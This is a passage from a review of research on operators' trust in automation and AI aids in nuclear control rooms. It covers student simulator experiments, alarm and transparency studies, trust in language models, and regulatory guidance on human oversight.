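For detection, the formula counts only correct responses that students entered in the procedure system. It leaves out those they made directly on the panel, in more than a third of the detection steps. Students may have had little use for the automation in these steps, because it gave its result ten seconds after a five-minute watch had ended, while a correct response took students four seconds on average. Many may have acted before the automation reported anything, as air traffic controllers often did before an alert.

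The 47% is therefore poor evidence of distrust. Watkins and colleagues suggest that relying too little on the automation may have contributed to poor detection, which is possible for the 17% of steps that students got wrong. Dependence in detection rose from 41% in the easier scenario to 52% in the harder one. The rise was statistically significant, but it amounts to 0.4 of a step per student, since each scenario had four detection steps.

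Trust scores were only weakly correlated with dependence (−0.15 to 0.26), and none of the correlations was significant. Stated trust and reliance may really have differed, as they did in some of the experiments on AI advice. But a measure that mixes acceptance with accuracy could also hide a link between them.

### Beliefs about perfect automation

Before each experiment, students completed the questionnaire that Merritt's team developed to measure high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking. If all-or-none thinking makes people react badly to errors, students who scored higher on it should have trusted the automation less afterwards. Watkins and colleagues report correlations instead of average scores, so their results do not show how common these beliefs were.

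| Scenario | Correlation of all-or-none thinking with trust | Correlation of high expectations with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 6, management by consent | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Experiment 6, management by exception | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Experiment 7, easier | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Experiment 7, harder | −0.25 | 0.15 |

None of these correlations is significant. In Experiment 7, which had more failures, the correlations for all-or-none thinking were in the predicted direction. With about 30 students, though, a correlation of −0.26 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.1. The researchers estimate that Experiment 7 had only a 38% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

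All-or-none thinkers reported a higher workload in the checking steps of Experiment 7, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 in the two scenarios. Watkins and colleagues suggest that these students paid more attention because they were sensitive to failures. If so, an operator could give a normal trust rating after an error and still be working harder because of her doubts.

High expectations may also have led to over-reliance. In the easier scenario, students with higher expectations were more likely to approve an unsafe power rate (correlation 0.47). But this is one of 180 correlations between attitudes and accuracy in the same table. About nine would pass the usual significance test by chance, and 19 did. Several of those 19 duplicate each other, since a student who approves an unsafe rate has also failed to reject it.

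These experiments do not show whether experienced operators would react the same way. The NRC programme had earlier found that former operators' workload responses were broadly similar to students', but it has not made the same comparison for trust. An operator who knows how a failed valve affects the rest of the plant may catch more errors than a student and judge them more harshly.

### Alarms that express doubt

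An alarm that is either on or off presents every warning as equally certain. A three-state alarm adds an intermediate level, which usually signals a possible problem. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld* (2015) tested both kinds with undergraduates, who ran a simplified plant and diagnosed simple and more complex faults. The students performed better with three-state alarms and trusted them more.

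Because performance improved, this is better evidence than a rise in trust ratings alone. It also fits the drone study, in which civilians lost less trust after an error if the drone had stated how certain it was. An AI aid could likewise mark valve A as a possible fault instead of a definite one. But the experiment had students compare types of alarm and did not test whether a third state speeds up recovery after an error.

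### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Licensed crews took part in separate research on automation transparency. Designers make automation transparent by displaying what it is doing, what it is responsible for and how it affects the plant. They hope this will help operators understand it better and trust it more appropriately.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on whether transparent automation improves operators' performance. All three used full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of local automation, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the results supported the expected performance benefits. In the other experiment, the automation took control of the plant to carry out procedures and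 had its own dedicated displays, and the benefits did not reappear.

An AI system that works through an emergency procedure is more like the automation in that last experiment. A display that helps operators follow a tank's level controller may therefore be a poor guide to designing a display for an AI agent. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to such agents.

Transparency can also raise trust without improving decisions. Watkins and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau in which a transparent control-room interface increased operators' trust and situational awareness but did not improve overall performance. It made operators worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had to watch the automation as well as the plant. An operator who has just seen an aid fail might ask for more information about how it works, then miss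 something else while reading it.

Transparency has had mixed effects on trust in military experiments. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, review tests of a model that specifies what a computer agent should tell its human partner. In some tests, more information clearly raised trust, but in others the effect appeared only in particular blocks of trials. The displays also differed between tests, even when researchers based them on the same level of the model, so it is hard to tell which information helped.

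In other fields, engineers call a system transparent when it works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues partly blame this kind of design for the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. The developers had deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function in the background. An operator who doesn't know that a function exists has no mental model of it to use when it fails.

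### A crew with falsified indicators

In the valve case, the aid was wrong because somebody had mixed up its sensor data. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied how operators themselves cope with bad data. They had a crew of two operators handle leaks of reactor coolant in a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. For each of two types of leak, the crew had one scenario with true readings and two in which some indicators falsely showed normal conditions.

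The core had enough cooling in every scenario, with help from automatic safety systems. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings, but two people are far too few for a useful test. Both also completed the scenarios with true readings first, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels.

The operators noticed something wrong with the indicators in a few scenarios, and in one case joked about a cyber-attack. Adams and colleagues did not ask them how much they trusted the readings. The pilot did have some of what a recovery study would need, because the crew also faced other malfunctions with true indicators, mixed in random order with the false scenarios. Comparing how the crew treated true indicators before and after a false scenario might have shown whether doubt carried over, but the researchers did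 not analyse these runs.

The operators also said that in a real emergency, diagnosis mostly waits until the plant is stable. They spent the first day of the experiment trying to work out what had gone wrong, then switched to just following the procedures, which they considered more realistic. If other crews work this way, ignoring a diagnostic aid's correct diagnosis may do less harm in an emergency than in a slow fault like the one in the valve case. Distrust of an AI that selects or carries out procedures could do more harm.

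Other studies suggest that experienced operators may differ from students. Watkins and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2006) in which experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand, even though automatic resetting was faster and took less effort. In a 1999 study by Tasset and colleagues, the more efficient the automation was, the less operators trusted it. Both results suggest that good performance alone may not restore an operator's trust, though neither shows what happens after an error.

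Watkins and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Nystad, Kaarstad and McDonald, who found that operators under high workload could settle on the wrong explanation for odd instrument readings because they had not considered others. An operator who rejects an AI's diagnosis during a busy shift may therefore replace it with a worse one.

### Trust in language models for plants

Research on trust in language models for plants is at an earlier stage. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers from human factors research and sorted them by topic:

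| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the system | 21 |
| Its performance | 9 |
| Perceived risk | 6 |
| The operator's skill | 5 |

They borrow a formula from Stanton and Jensen in which trust depends on two things:

trust = f(user's potential to trust, perceived trustworthiness of the system)

The second term depends on the user, the system and the context. Yamani and colleagues suggest describing the system by adding up its scores on six attributes, including safety, robustness and privacy. A simple sum would let good privacy make up for poor accuracy, even though good privacy doesn't help an operator whom the system has sent to the wrong valve. Yamani and colleagues say further research has to find the right weights. The formula also has no explicit term for time or past errors, so it cannot predict how long a loss of trust will last.

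The review gives some reason to expect that operators will differ in how readily they trust an AI aid. In a meta-analysis it cites, people trusted AI more if they understood the system better or had more expertise in the task, while age made no significant difference. Evidence on risk was contradictory, as people relied on automation more in some risky situations and less in others. As of June 2025, according to Yamani and colleagues, nobody had studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

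At the time, the team was testing whether colour-coding a language model's confidence in each answer changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. It was also extending the work to compare university students with Idaho National Laboratory employees. That comparison could show whether familiarity with nuclear work changes how people treat an AI's answers, though laboratory employees are not necessarily licensed operators.

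Bye asks whether a diagnostic aid has to be right every time or whether operators could use it to explore possible causes. These experiments could help to answer that question. An operator who expects a list of possibilities has less reason to lose trust when one of them is wrong, but she has to do more of the checking herself.

He also suggests what he calls a wild idea, giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. In the Berlin experiments, experiencing failures in training did make people check more. In a working plant, though, operators would fail to catch some of the bad advice. The students in Experiment 7 may have approved up to 47% of the wrong checking results, so planted errors should be kept to a simulator.

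### What the nuclear studies measured

The studies with the most realistic participants have the least to say about trust after an error, and those with trust scores used students.

| Study | Participants | Simulator | Kind of failure | Recovery of trust measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins and colleagues, Experiment 6 | 45 students | Simplified version of a plant simulator | Two wrong results per scenario | No; trust rated once after each scenario |
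| Watkins and colleagues, Experiment 7 | 31 students | Same | Six wrong results per scenario | No; trust rated once after each scenario |
| *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld* | Undergraduates | Microworld | Plant faults, with two kinds of alarm | Not a stated aim |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, three experiments | Licensed crews | Full-scope | Not the focus; compared displays | Not a stated aim |
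| Adams and colleagues | One crew of two operators | Full-scope | Indicators falsely showing normal readings | No; trust not measured |

To see whether distrust lasts through a few days off shift, researchers would have to bring the same licensed crews back to the simulator over several weeks.

### Binding rules and advice

In the United States, only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders contain legally binding requirements. Much of the detail on human factors is in guidance for NRC reviewers, which does not bind plants. The table separates binding requirements from guidance and adds the European Union's AI Act, which Bye discusses.

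| Source | Status | What it asks that bears on trust |
|---|---|---|
| NRC regulations on control rooms | Binding | State-of-the-art human factors work, and licensed staff in the control room whenever the reactor is operating |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | A design that keeps staff vigilant and their workload acceptable |
| NUREG-0700, Revision 3 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | Suitable displays for monitoring automation, alerts about its status and ways to control it |
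| Research Information Letter by Watkins and colleagues | Research; neither a rule nor guidance | Training that helps operators match their trust to the reliability of each function |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | Human oversight of AI |

As Watkins, Bye and their colleagues describe them, none of these provisions sets a level of trust that operators should have or a procedure for returning an AI aid to use after an error. A plant that adopted a staged return would have to write most of the criteria itself. It could define the stages using NUREG-0700's five levels of automation, which are, from least to most automated: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. After an error, for example, the plant could move an aid from operation by exception to operation by consent.

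Bye argues that testing requirements should stay the same whatever technology a system uses. Developers would have to verify how they built the system and validate the finished product together with its users. He thinks this is easier for some machine-learning programs, because engineers can check to some extent whether they give the same output for the same input. He says that people cannot, in principle, fully trust language models, because these models can invent answers. Bye also questions what human oversight means if the person overseeing an AI has no insight into it. An operator who approves each diagnosis because she cannot check it has only a formal role in overseeing the AI.

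Watkins and colleagues suggest that tests should include long scenarios and more than one measure of workload. In their Experiment 7, students rated their workload as very low but responded correctly to only 58% of the changes on the 12 extra gauges. A short test that asked operators only how busy they felt could miss this. The researchers also suggest that reviewers consider whether a system stays safe when its users trust it too much or too little, which would mean testing it with both kinds of user.

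The letter suggests that reviewers could look for courses that teach operators how reliable each function is and help them reach an appropriate level of trust. It does not prescribe how to teach this or how often to repeat it.

Regulators may face the same problem when they use AI themselves. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, notes that the NRC's human-factors guidance covers how staff should judge other organisations' automation but not how they should use AI in their own reviews. If reviewers come to rely on an AI that is usually right, they may stop checking it and miss errors in the safety evidence for another AI. Stein recommends that reviewers verify the AI's results independently, trace them to the underlying evidence and periodically do reviews by hand.

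He also doubts that explanations will protect people from a faulty AI. In a study of clinicians that he cites, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a significant improvement. Showing operators an AI's reasons may satisfy a demand for transparency without helping them reject its errors.

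Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, but complying with procedures did not have the same effect. Requiring two operators to check an AI's diagnosis may therefore add little if each assumes the other has done it.
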